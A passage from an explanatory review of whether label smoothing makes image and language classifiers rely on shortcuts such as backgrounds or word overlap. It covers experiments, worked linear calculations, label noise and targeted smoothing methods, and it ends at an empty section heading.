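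### Faint background colours

The second image experiment uses all ten MNIST handwritten digits. Chidambaram and Ge gave each digit class its own background colour, so dark (at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255) that people can hardly tell the colours apart. In the test images they swapped the colours between classes, so a network that relied on the background would do badly.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units and tried the same 20 settings of each regulariser, again with five runs each. Label smoothing and mixup gave high test error at every setting, while every positive weight-decay setting gave much lower error. The theorems cover only linear classifiers with two classes, so this result extends the pattern to a small network with ten classes. The experiment is also closer to ordinary shortcut learning, because a background colour that correlates with the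 label is a more natural shortcut than an altered pixel.

Chidambaram and Ge note that weight decay succeeds only because the colours are dark. A network needs large weights to use a faint colour, and weight decay penalises large weights. The pen strokes are bright, so the network can use them with smaller weights. They add that smoothing and mixup would fail with brighter colours too.

An earlier experiment with a bright pixel supports this. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using a fixed position and extreme colour for each class, and left the test images unchanged. A ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.6%, even though training included ordinary weight decay. Adding mixup raised it only to 33.1%. Cutout, which covers random patches of the training images, raised it to 61.7%, presumably because the patch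 sometimes hid the pixel. They did not test label smoothing.

Weight decay thus penalises features that need large weights, whether or not they are shortcuts. It failed on the linear task of Puli and colleagues, where the shortcut was the larger feature. That task and the faint-background task are close to mirror images:

| | Linear task of Puli and colleagues | MNIST with faint backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
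| Size of the shortcut | Ten times the core feature | Much fainter than the digit |
| Shortcut right in training | 90% of examples | All examples |
| Variation in the core feature | None | Large |
| Weight decay | Failed | Worked |
| Limiting margins | Worked | Failed |

For the linear task, "limiting margins" refers to the margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues tested, and for MNIST it refers to label smoothing.

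### When consistent features help

The preference for consistent features can also improve accuracy. On ordinary benchmarks the test images resemble the training images, so a feature that is consistent across a class in training usually predicts that class in testing too. Chidambaram and Ge trained three sizes of ResNet on the unaltered CIFAR datasets, with weight decay alone and with weight decay plus label smoothing. The table gives averages over five runs. Output variance measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between images of the same class.

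| Dataset and network | Test error, weight decay | Test error, with smoothing | Output variance, weight decay | Output variance, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.40% | 7.96% | 0.133 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 7.36% | 7.24% | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 6.87% | 6.90% | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 31.59% | 28.55% | 0.406 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 29.41% | 28.58% | 0.383 | 0.257 |
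| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 28.69% | 27.74% | 0.373 | 0.269 |

Smoothing lowered the average error in five of the six cases and the output variance in all six. The gains on CIFAR-10 were no larger than the variation between runs. The biggest gain, three points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, is also uncertain, because the smoothed runs had a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

Making fewer mistakes could explain part of the drop in output variance, since a wrong prediction differs a lot from the right ones. It can't explain all of it, because ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 made slightly more mistakes with smoothing and still had a lower output variance. The results also don't show that lower variance caused the better accuracy.

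Smoothing also usually made the last hidden layer's activations more uniform within each class. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their variance fell from 198 to 33. ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 was again the exception, with variance rising from 491 to 2,280 but differing enormously between runs.

The evidence that smoothing favours shortcuts comes from linear classifiers and one small network. In both image tasks, the shortcut was also right for every training example, so there was no minority group from which the classifier could learn that the shortcut could be wrong. Chidambaram and Ge did not test Waterbirds or CelebA, which do contain such examples, and they describe larger experiments as future work.

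### A worked example with two features

A small calculation can connect these results to the equal-margin argument. Take a linear classifier with one core feature and one shortcut, and multiply both by the label as before:

- The core feature is 1 plus noise with an average of zero and a variance of v.
- The shortcut is +1 when it is right, which happens at a rate of r, and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is c = 2r − 1 and its variance is 1 − c².

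If the core feature has weight a and the shortcut has weight b, the margin is a × core + b × shortcut. Treat the smoothed loss as squared error around the ideal margin m. The average squared error is then

(a + bc − m)² + a²v + b²(1 − c²).

The first term measures how far the average margin is from the ideal one. The other two measure how much the core feature and the shortcut make the margins vary. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

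core weight = m(1 − c²) / (1 − c² + v)

shortcut weight = mcv / (1 − c² + v).

Each weight is proportional to the feature's average divided by its variance, so a consistent feature gets a large weight. The weights have the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, the classifier that Beck and colleagues derived for label smoothing on normally distributed data.

With r = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, c is 0.9 and the shortcut's variance is 0.19. The table uses m = 2.94 and adds the case of a shortcut that is always right:

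| Shortcut right | Core noise v | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Average margin, majority | Average margin, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 2.80 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.47 | 2.23 | 2.70 | −1.76 |
| 100% | Any value above 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 | −2.94 |

The minority margin in the last row is for new examples, since training would contain none.

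The first row is the case Puli and colleagues studied, without their noise features, and the last is the case Chidambaram and Ge studied. Both rows are exact for label smoothing. In each, one feature can put every training example at the ideal margin, where the smoothed loss is lowest, and any weight on the other feature would spread the margins out. If the core feature had no noise and the shortcut were always right, the two features would be identical in training, so no loss could favour one over the other.

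Between these extremes, the classifier uses both features. When v is 0.19, the core feature and the shortcut vary equally and get similar weights. An average minority example is then barely on the right side of the decision boundary.

### How good is the approximation?

The two middle rows are approximate because squared error penalises margins that are too large and too small equally, whereas the smoothed loss rises steeply below the ideal margin and slowly above it.

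Under squared error, the smoothing strength changes only m, so it scales both weights by the same factor and leaves every decision unchanged. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear classifiers trained with squared error in general in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They also warn that such results may not hold for other losses. In their example, mixup has no effect under squared error but changes the solution under cross-entropy.

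Label smoothing with cross-entropy is another such case. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the training data are unlimited, numerical integration gives the best weights for the real smoothed loss. With ε = 0.1 and v = 0.19, they are about 2.04 for the core feature and 1.00 for the shortcut, so the classifier relies on the shortcut less than the approximation suggests. The next table gives the resulting accuracy on minority examples when the shortcut is right 95% of the time:

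| Core noise v | Core feature alone | Plain training | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 99% | 95% | 88% | 59% |
| 1 | 84% | 32% | 12% | Below 0.1% |

Smoothing falls between plain training and squared error, as expected, because it becomes plain training as ε approaches 0 and behaves like squared error as ε approaches 1. In both rows, smoothing lowers accuracy on the minority group, but average accuracy changes much less. When v is 0.19, minority accuracy is seven points lower with smoothing than with plain training, while average accuracy falls only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

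A more flexible model would avoid this loss, because smoothing doesn't change its decisions when data is unlimited. The ideal smoothed output never exceeds 0.95, however clear the evidence. A linear classifier can't reproduce this cap because its score keeps growing with the features, so it compensates by giving less weight to the noisier feature. A deep network can learn outputs that level off, so the harm in this table may be smaller or absent in practice.

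Limited data can reverse the comparison between plain training and label smoothing. With unlimited data, memorising has no benefit, so plain training does well in this example whenever the core feature is clean enough. But in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, where data was limited, plain training relied on the shortcut and memorised noise, whereas smoothing should lead the model to use the noise-free core feature.

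### How consistent must the core feature be?

In the worked example, a classifier gets most minority examples right only if the core feature has more weight than the shortcut. Under squared error this requires

v < (1 − c²) / c.

For plain training with normal noise and unlimited data, the condition is v < 2 / ln(r / (1 − r)). The limits depend heavily on how often the shortcut is right:

| Shortcut right | Largest v, squared error | Largest v, plain training |
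|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.44 |

The core feature has to be cleaner when exceptions to the shortcut are rarer, and this limit tightens much faster under squared error. With ordinary label smoothing, the limit should usually fall between the two columns, closer to the squared-error column when smoothing is strong. Stronger smoothing is therefore riskier when a shortcut is almost always right.

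Waterbirds corresponds to the middle row, but its backgrounds are less consistent than the shortcut in the example, because the scenery differs from picture to picture even when it matches the bird. The birds vary too, and how much depends on what the network has already learned. Smoothing might favour the bird in a pretrained network that responds to webbed feet or a hooked bill in any pose, because v would be small. A network trained from scratch on 4,795 pictures would probably have a much larger v, so smoothing might favour the background.

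## Is label smoothing a form of label noise, and does that harm minority groups?

Label smoothing has the same average loss as random label noise, but it never gives an example a wrong label. This matters for minority groups because the best-understood harm from label noise comes from wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training, so the network has to memorise them.

Suppose someone replaces each training label, with probability ε, by a class drawn at random from all K classes. Averaged over the draws, the loss on an example with label y is

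(1 − ε) × (loss for y) + (ε/K) × (sum of the losses for all K classes),

which is exactly the cross-entropy against the smoothed target. The draw sometimes returns the original class, so the share of labels that actually change is smaller than ε:

flip rate = ε(K − 1)/K.

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the flip rate is 5%. Papers on noisy labels usually report the flip rate, so "10% noise" on Waterbirds corresponds to ε = 0.2.

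### Fixed wrong labels

Real label noise is drawn once and leaves some pictures with the wrong label. Flipping 5% of the Waterbirds training labels at random would mislabel about 240 pictures, as many as there are in the minority groups. Most would come from the largest group, so about 175 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", along with about 53 real waterbirds on land that kept their correct label. About three quarters of the birds on land labeled "waterbird" would therefore be landbirds.

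Smoothing with ε = 0.1 instead gives all 3,498 landbirds on land the same target, 0.95 for "landbird". Early in training, the two methods push the network in the same direction on average, because their average gradients are equal for any given set of weights. Their effects differ once the network starts to fit individual pictures, because with fixed noise it can bring the loss close to zero by memorising the 240 wrong labels, which don't exist under smoothing.

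### Why smoothing can help when labels are already wrong

If smoothing resembles added noise, it should worsen the effect of noisy labels. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) compares smoothing with backward correction, a standard method that undoes a known amount of noise. Backward correction subtracts a uniform part from the target, whereas smoothing adds one. If noise flips 20% of the labels in a two-class problem, the ideal output for an obvious waterbird is 0.80. Backward correction restores it to 1, but smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it further, to 0.77.

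Smoothing still improved accuracy. With 20% noise in the training labels, it raised a ResNet-32's accuracy on clean test images from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best smoothing strength added only 0.7 points, while forward correction, which applies the assumed noise to the model's predictions instead of the training targets, added 2.5 points.

The CIFAR-100 network's predictions on its own training images suggest why smoothing helped:

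| Smoothing strength ε | Correct on well-labelled images | Correct on mislabelled images | Repeats the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

Smoothing more than halved the share of wrong labels that the network had learned. But expected calibration error on the test set barely changed at ε = 0.1, from 0.111 without smoothing to 0.108, and rose to 0.156 at ε = 0.2.

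Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit of smoothing as a kind of weight shrinkage. In a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − ε. This leaves every decision unchanged, as temperature scaling does, so it can't be the whole explanation. In a more convincing example, they trained logistic regression on two clusters of points and flipped 5% of the labels in one cluster. The wrong labels pulled the decision boundary towards that cluster, and both smoothing and weight decay moved it back. They left the formal link between smoothing and shrinkage open.

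It is unclear whether this benefit extends to minority groups. A network that relies on the background cannot distinguish a waterbird in a bamboo forest from a mislabelled landbird, since both have a label that doesn't match the background. A method that weakens the fit to such labels could also weaken the influence of minority examples. Results on the well-labelled CIFAR-100 images did not worsen on average, but an average can hide harm to a small group, and the experiment had no shortcut groups to measure.

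### Negative smoothing at high noise rates

Later work found that the benefit depends on the amount of noise. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives a best smoothing strength for noisy labels and leaves open whether smoothing helps when labels are clean. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best strength can be negative.

Their reasoning is that noise has already smoothed the labels. With two classes, a flip rate of e has the same average effect as smoothing with strength 2e. If ε* is the best strength for clean data, the strength to use on noisy data is

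(ε* − 2e) / (1 − 2e).

For ε* = 0.1, a flip rate of 5% provides all the smoothing needed, so the best amount to add is zero. At a flip rate of 20%, the formula gives −0.5, which means targets of 1.25 for the labelled class and −0.25 for the other. If ε* is zero, the formula reproduces backward correction.

The results on CIFAR-10 broadly agree:

| Labels flipped | No smoothing | Best positive strength | Best negative strength |
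|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |

This work and that of Lukasik and colleagues both found that ordinary smoothing clearly beat no smoothing at 20% label noise, a level both tested, although *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) contrasts the two. Positive smoothing did harm only when most labels were wrong.

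The table is also somewhat biased towards negative smoothing, because Wei and colleagues tried six negative strengths and only three positive ones. Negative smoothing often got stuck in poor solutions, so for each strength they reported the better of two runs, one from scratch and one from a partly trained model. On clean data, both positive and negative smoothing beat zero, which a theory with a single best strength doesn't explain. When they flipped labels between particular classes instead of uniformly, positive smoothing did better than negative smoothing at a noise rate of 20% (90.5% against 89.7%). Early-learning regularisation, a method designed for noisy labels, reached 88.9% at 60% uniform noise, far above any kind of smoothing.

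Negative smoothing would probably be a poor defence against shortcuts. In a two-class problem, it rewards large margins instead of penalising them, so the loss keeps falling as margins grow (in one test, the average loss reached about −62,000). This would remove any benefit of holding margins equal.

### Label noise and spurious correlations

Fixed label noise can push plain training towards a shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove this for a linear model with enough noise features to memorise its training set. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they compare the size of the weights the model needs with and without the shortcut, which depends on how many examples it has to memorise in each case.

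A classifier that uses a perfect core feature must memorise every mislabelled example. A classifier that uses the shortcut must memorise the mislabelled majority examples and the correctly labelled minority examples. It gets mislabelled minority examples for free, because the shortcut points to the same wrong class as the label. For group sizes like those of Waterbirds, the counts are:

| Flip rate | To memorise with the core feature | To memorise with the shortcut | Difference |
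|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 5% | 240 | 456 | 216 |
| 10% | 480 | 672 | 192 |
| 25% | 1,199 | 1,319 | 120 |

In general the difference is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where n is the number of examples, γ is the share for which the shortcut is right and η is the flip rate. The core feature may itself need larger weights than the shortcut. If the extra squared weight exceeds this difference times the average cost of memorising one example, training prefers the shortcut. Noise lowers that threshold, but only by a fifth at a flip rate of 10%, so moderate noise decides the outcome only when the two strategies are already close.

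In Qiao and Low's simulation with 1,000 examples and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time, plain training classified new minority examples almost perfectly when the labels were clean. As they raised the share of flipped labels to 25%, minority error grew much faster than majority error. More training data reduced both errors. On Colored MNIST, plain training and mixup also lost accuracy quickly as noise increased. IRM and V-REx, two methods that penalise differences between training environments, lost less accuracy and memorised fewer wrong labels.

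The evidence from photographs is weaker. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, with different shares of minority examples, and flipped 10% of the labels. With plain training, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on Waterbirds and from 71.7% to 65.4% on CelebA. V-REx did better than plain training on both noisy datasets, but IRM did worse. When each group was its own environment, both methods did worse than plain training under noise. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too few training steps to memorise much, and that gender may be no easier to learn than hair colour.

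The size of the drop also varies between studies. Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, also flipped 10% of labels, but with plain training, accuracy fell by only four points on the worst Waterbirds group and one point on the worst CelebA group. Worst-group accuracy was only 68.7% and 48.7% before the flips, so the networks may already have relied heavily on the shortcut and had less accuracy to lose.

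### Does the argument carry over to smoothing?

The memorisation argument does not apply to label smoothing. Smoothing creates no mislabelled examples, so the first row of the table holds at every smoothing strength: using the core feature requires no memorisation, while using the shortcut requires memorising all 240 minority pictures. In a linear model, changing the ideal margin multiplies the weights of both classifiers by the same factor, so it doesn't favour either one. Chidambaram and Ge showed that smoothing can still favour a shortcut when the core feature varies too much, but this effect doesn't involve wrong labels.

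Smoothing might instead resist noise in the way IRM does. Qiao and Low attribute IRM's resistance to a gradient that reverses once the logit for the given label passes a threshold, which keeps the network from becoming confident about a memorised label. Label smoothing also reverses the gradient, but much later. Calculated from their formula, IRM's reversal starts at a logit of about 0.01 with a penalty strength of 100. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reverses the gradient at a margin of 2.94. A network that favours the wrong label by that margin has already memorised the mislabelled picture, so smoothing limits confidence in a wrong label without preventing the network from learning it. Qiao and Low did not include label smoothing in their comparison.

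### Searching for minority examples among the errors

Noise causes a more direct problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which find minority examples by looking at a first model's mistakes. Mislabelled examples and minority examples both tend to have high loss. Suppose the first model uses only the background and noise has flipped 10% of the Waterbirds labels. Its predictions differ from the given labels on 672 pictures, of which 456 are mislabelled majority pictures and only 216 are correctly labelled minority ones. With a better first model, a larger share of the selected pictures would be mislabelled, and a model that recognised every bird would select only the 480 mislabelled pictures.

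Giving these pictures extra weight teaches the second model the wrong labels. In tests by Oh and colleagues, the average accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds fell from 86.5% with clean labels to 10.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. Random guessing would get 50%, so the second model had apparently learned to give the wrong answer.

Their alternative selects the examples on which the first model is least certain, measured by the entropy of its prediction. This entropy doesn't depend on the example's label, so in their theoretical model the selected examples are no more likely than others to be mislabelled. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the selected pictures came from minority groups, compared with 5% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 81.8%, almost the same as with clean labels.

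Selecting examples by entropy works only if the first model has learned something about the birds, so that bird and background can indicate different labels. The uncertain predictions of the best background-only classifier would be for water scenes, which include landbirds on water but no waterbirds on land.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, studied methods that keep a network's features and retrain only its last layer. They point out that a noise-resistant loss doesn't help the search for errors, because a robust model's correct predictions differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabeled examples end up in the error set. They first replace each label with a majority vote among the most similar training examples. One round corrected most of the wrong labels at 20% noise.

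Voting fails when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels only in those groups. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 60%, the voting method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Their method scored 78.3% at the 60% rate. It weights training pictures by their similarity to a small set of minority examples with the same label, but it needs clean labels and group annotations for that set.

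Group annotations for the training data don't solve the problem if they contain errors. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari et al., 2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that methods that rebalance groups get steadily closer to plain training as annotation errors increase. If 5% of the examples belong to minority groups and 5% of the background annotations are wrong, half the examples marked as minority belong to the majority.

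### Smoothing the first model

There is only indirect evidence on whether label smoothing would help a first model find minority examples. The closest comes from Oh and colleagues, whose first model used a confidence penalty together with a noise-resistant loss. In a two-dimensional example, a network trained without the penalty was so confident about the minority points that the entropy search missed them. In their tests on the image benchmarks, they also credited the combination of the penalty and the loss. But the confidence penalty and label smoothing have opposite effects on misclassified examples.

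Smoothing could also make an entropy search worse. The search depends on ranking examples by uncertainty, and Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing damages a similar ranking, which places right answers above wrong ones. The tight clusters that smoothing produces could give a waterbird on land almost the same entropy as a waterbird on water.

When labels are clean, smoothing might help methods that search for minority examples among a first model's errors. If the first model memorises minority examples, it classifies them correctly and the search misses them. Lukasik and colleagues found in their experiments that smoothing reduced the memorisation of unusual labels. When labels are noisy, this reduction would also leave more mislabelled examples among the errors.

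A first model can be more useful if it relies more on the shortcut. In their work on annotation errors, Stromberg and colleagues deliberately trained a first model with a very strong penalty on the absolute size of its weights, so that it would use mainly the shortcut and misclassify the minority examples. Label smoothing could serve the same purpose where the shortcut is more consistent than the core feature, but this reliance on the shortcut would be harmful in the final model.

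## Does it help to smooth some examples more than others?

Smoothing suspected shortcut examples more than others has improved accuracy on language test sets where the shortcut fails. The studies that found this did not compare it with smoothing all examples equally, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing which examples to smooth.

Uniform smoothing gives every Waterbirds picture with the same label the same target, whether or not the background matches the bird, so it adds no information about the shortcut. Targeted smoothing lowers the target only for examples where the shortcut seems to predict the label, and leaves the other targets unsmoothed.

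Lightly smoothing only the majority pictures would have little effect. With ε = 0.1, the best background-only classifier would still assign 93.5% to "landbird" for land scenes, compared with 93.6% under uniform smoothing. To bring its predictions down to 50%, the target would have to drop to about 0.51 for landbirds on land and 0.59 for waterbirds on water. Targets that low would also remove most of what the model could learn about birds from these pictures, so it would need enough minority pictures to learn from instead.

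### Soft Label Encoding

He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, use smoothing of about this strength on two language tasks. In the first, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training set, MNLI, has a well-known shortcut, which is that the answer is usually "entailment" if the second sentence repeats words from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs that break this rule, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" followed by "The actor danced".

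The second task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Models trained on its dataset, FEVER, often guess from the claim's wording alone. Two "symmetric" test sets, each with about 700 claim-evidence pairs, include claims whose wording can mislead such a model.

Soft Label Encoding (SoftLE) has five steps:

1. Train a teacher, here the language model BERT, on ordinary labels.
2. Find the training examples on which the teacher's confidence c exceeds a threshold (0.9 for MNLI, 0.88 for FEVER), and give each a shortcut degree s = log(c + 0.2), with the logarithm to base 1.48.
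3. Add a dummy class with a target of s, and lower the labelled class's target to 1 − s.
4. Train a student on ordinary labels for two passes through the data, then on the new targets.
5. Ignore the dummy class when making predictions.

If the teacher assigns 99% probability to "entailment" for the pair "The doctor and the actor arrived" and "The doctor arrived", the shortcut degree is ln 1.19 / ln 1.48, or 0.444. The target becomes 0.556 for "entailment", 0.444 for the dummy class and zero for the other two answers. If the teacher had assigned only 85%, the target for "entailment" would have stayed at 1.

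The dummy class makes SoftLE less like label smoothing than it looks. The loss on an example splits exactly into two parts:

SoftLE loss = loss for predicting s + (1 − s) × cross-entropy over the real classes.

The second part is plain cross-entropy with a smaller weight, so it sets no ideal margin between the real classes. SoftLE therefore gives suspected shortcut examples roughly half their usual weight and adds the task of predicting their scores. If s were the same for every example, the second part would have the same best solution as plain training, so any benefit should come from the differences in s or from the added task.

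The results for BERT were:

| Test set | Plain training | SoftLE |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 84.5% | 81.2% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| FEVER (ordinary) | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| FEVER symmetric 1 | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| FEVER symmetric 2 | 62.2% | 66.9% |

SoftLE raised accuracy by about five points on each shortcut-breaking set. It lowered accuracy by three points on ordinary MNLI examples but improved it on ordinary FEVER examples. With RoBERTa, a related language model, accuracy rose by 4.0 and 2.8 points on the symmetric sets and fell by 0.2 points on ordinary FEVER examples.

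These gains are less certain than they look. The sampling error on each symmetric score is almost two points, and He and colleagues report no variation between runs. They also chose the threshold that gave the best debiasing effect. The plain baseline may be weak too. Another team's BERT scored 57.9% and 64.4% on the same two sets, and SoftLE's gains over those scores would be about half as large. The gains also fell to 2.6 and 1.7 points without the two initial passes on ordinary labels.

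### Confidence regularisation

The other team, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, proposed confidence regularisation in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020). Their method uses a second, biased model whose input is limited to the shortcut. For HANS, they gave this model features such as the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. For FEVER, they gave it only the claim. The probability it assigns to the correct label, β, measures how strongly the shortcut alone predicts that label.

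They also trained an ordinary BERT teacher and softened its output p on each example:

target for class j = p_j^(1 − β) / (the sum over all classes k of p_k^(1 − β)).

The target is the teacher's own output when β is 0 and approaches a uniform distribution as β approaches 1. The formula multiplies every gap between the teacher's logits by 1 − β, so it is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example. A student with the same design as the teacher then learns from these targets alone.

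For the doctor and the actor, suppose the teacher gives 0.99 to "entailment" and 0.005 to each alternative. The targets would be:

| Training | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Uniform smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | – |
| SoftLE | 0.556 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Confidence regularisation, β = 0.9 | 0.459 | 0.270 | 0.270 | – |
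| Confidence regularisation, β = 0.3 | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | – |

SoftLE needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut because it treats high teacher confidence as a sign of one. Confidence regularisation requires someone to identify the shortcut first, but it can then smooth two examples by different amounts even if the teacher is equally confident on both. It also moves probability to the other real classes, so it does limit the gaps between the real classes' logits.

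Utama and colleagues tested only language tasks, but the formula's effect on Waterbirds can be calculated. Suppose the biased model is the best background-only classifier and the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to every correct training label. The targets for the correct class would be 0.53 for landbirds on land, 0.74 for waterbirds on water and above 0.99 in both minority groups. The background would then help the student much less, because the best predictions it could make from the background alone would be 52% "landbird" for land scenes and 63% "waterbird" for water scenes, down from 98% and 85%.

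This works only if the teacher has learned the minority labels. If it classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, β is close to zero, so the formula barely softens the wrong prediction before the student trains on it.

On the language tasks, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Test set | Plain training | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary) | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.1% |
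| FEVER (ordinary) | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| FEVER symmetric 1 | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| FEVER symmetric 2 | 64.4% | 66.2% |

The eight-point gain on HANS is large compared with the variation between runs, which was about one point, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples did not fall. Most of the gain came from two of the three kinds of HANS pair. Accuracy rose by 14 points where the second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first and by 9 where it is a complete clause from the first, but by only one point where it reuses the first sentence's words in a different order. Expected calibration error on MNLI also fell, from 0.090 to 0.054.

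Confidence regularisation did much worse at recognising duplicate questions, where word overlap is again the shortcut. The training data came from Quora, and the test set, PAWS, contains question pairs that share most of their words. Accuracy on PAWS pairs that are not duplicates rose from 9.8% to 19.8%, still far below chance. Accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to 91.0% on PAWS and from 88.4% to 85.0% on ordinary Quora pairs.

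Utama and colleagues traced this to the shortage of exceptions to the shortcut. The biased model gave the correct label more than 80% probability on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. As a result, many of the Quora targets were close to uniform, and the student learned little from them. Waterbirds would be even harder, because the background matches the correct label in 95% of the training pictures.

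### Smoothing by object size

*ONE SIZE DOESN'T FIT ALL* (Krothapalli and Abbott, 2020) sets the smoothing strength for images according to the size of the object. Image classifiers usually train on random crops, and some crops miss the object. When a crop shows only empty beach but keeps the label "gull", the network learns to use the beach to recognise gulls.

Their adaptive label smoothing uses the bounding box that annotators have drawn around the object:

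share moved away from the labelled class = 1 − (area of the box / area of the crop).

If a gull's box fills 30% of the crop, "gull" gets a target of 0.30, and the other 999 ImageNet classes share the remaining 0.70. If the crop contains no gull, "gull" gets a target of 0 and the other classes share the full 1.0, so the target is almost uniform.

To measure reliance on context, Krothapalli and Abbott blanked out the objects in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested the networks on what was left:

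| Training | Accuracy without objects | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.3% | 0.30 |
| Uniform smoothing | 6.2% | 0.21 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 4.7% | 0.02 |

Confidence was more than 90% lower than with plain training, but accuracy was only a quarter lower and still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. So the network could still identify some objects from their surroundings, and had mainly learned to give low confidence when no object was visible, as it was trained to do. The test doesn't show what would happen with a gull in a forest, where the object is present but the background is misleading.

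Adaptive smoothing also reduced accuracy and worsened calibration on ordinary images. Among networks trained on about half a million annotated pictures, accuracy was 68.0% with plain training, 68.7% with uniform smoothing and 64.8% with adaptive smoothing. Expected calibration error was 0.076, 0.046 and 0.182 respectively. The adaptive network's error was highest because its confidence follows the size of the object instead of its chance of being right. Mixing the adaptive target with 25% of the ordinary label restored accuracy to 68.1%, but calibration error was still 0.142. Features learned with adaptive smoothing did transfer well to finding objects in a new dataset, with an average precision of 0.311, compared with 0.290 for plain training and 0.304 for uniform smoothing.

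On a two-class benchmark, the formula can give the wrong class the higher target. A waterbird that fills 30% of the picture would get a target of 0.30 for "waterbird" and 0.70 for "landbird". Krothapalli and Abbott suggest mixing in more of the ordinary label when there are few classes. With two classes, the ordinary label would need at least half the weight to keep the correct class ahead in every crop.

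### Smoothing by time in intensive care

*Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Pace and colleagues, 2022) varies the smoothing over time. The main task is to predict, at each moment of a stay in intensive care, whether the patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. The ordinary label jumps from 0 to 1 exactly 12 hours before the failure, although little about the patient changes at that moment. Temporal label smoothing replaces the jump with a curve that rises over the 24 hours before the failure.

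When alarm thresholds were set so that half of all positive predictions were right, plain training caught 82.8% of failures in advance, uniform smoothing 83.8% and temporal smoothing 92.5%. This is good evidence that the choice of examples to smooth can matter. But temporal smoothing's curve also changes which hours count as mostly positive. Moving the jump from negative to positive labels closer to the failure, without softening any labels, gave about two thirds of temporal smoothing's improvement in AUPRC, a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds. For predicting death within 24 hours, moving the jump gave no improvement, while temporal smoothing raised AUPRC from 34.5 to 35.5.

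Yèche and colleagues also checked whether the gains came at the expense of particular patients. For circulatory failure, they measured AUPRC and the share of positive time points that the model caught at 50% precision (recall):

| Patients | AUPRC, plain | AUPRC, temporal | Recall, plain | Recall, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or under | 40.4 | 40.4 | 29.4% | 32.7% |
| Aged 50 to 70 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 29.6% | 32.6% |
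| Over 70 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Women | 39.3 | 41.2 | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Men | 39.1 | 40.4 | 29.0% | 32.0% |

Recall improved by about three points in every group, and no group's AUPRC fell. All the methods predicted death less well for women than for men, and temporal smoothing did not appear to widen that gap. These results are reassuring about fairness but provide little evidence about shortcuts, because the study did not identify a feature that misleads the model in any of these groups.

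### When the detector is wrong

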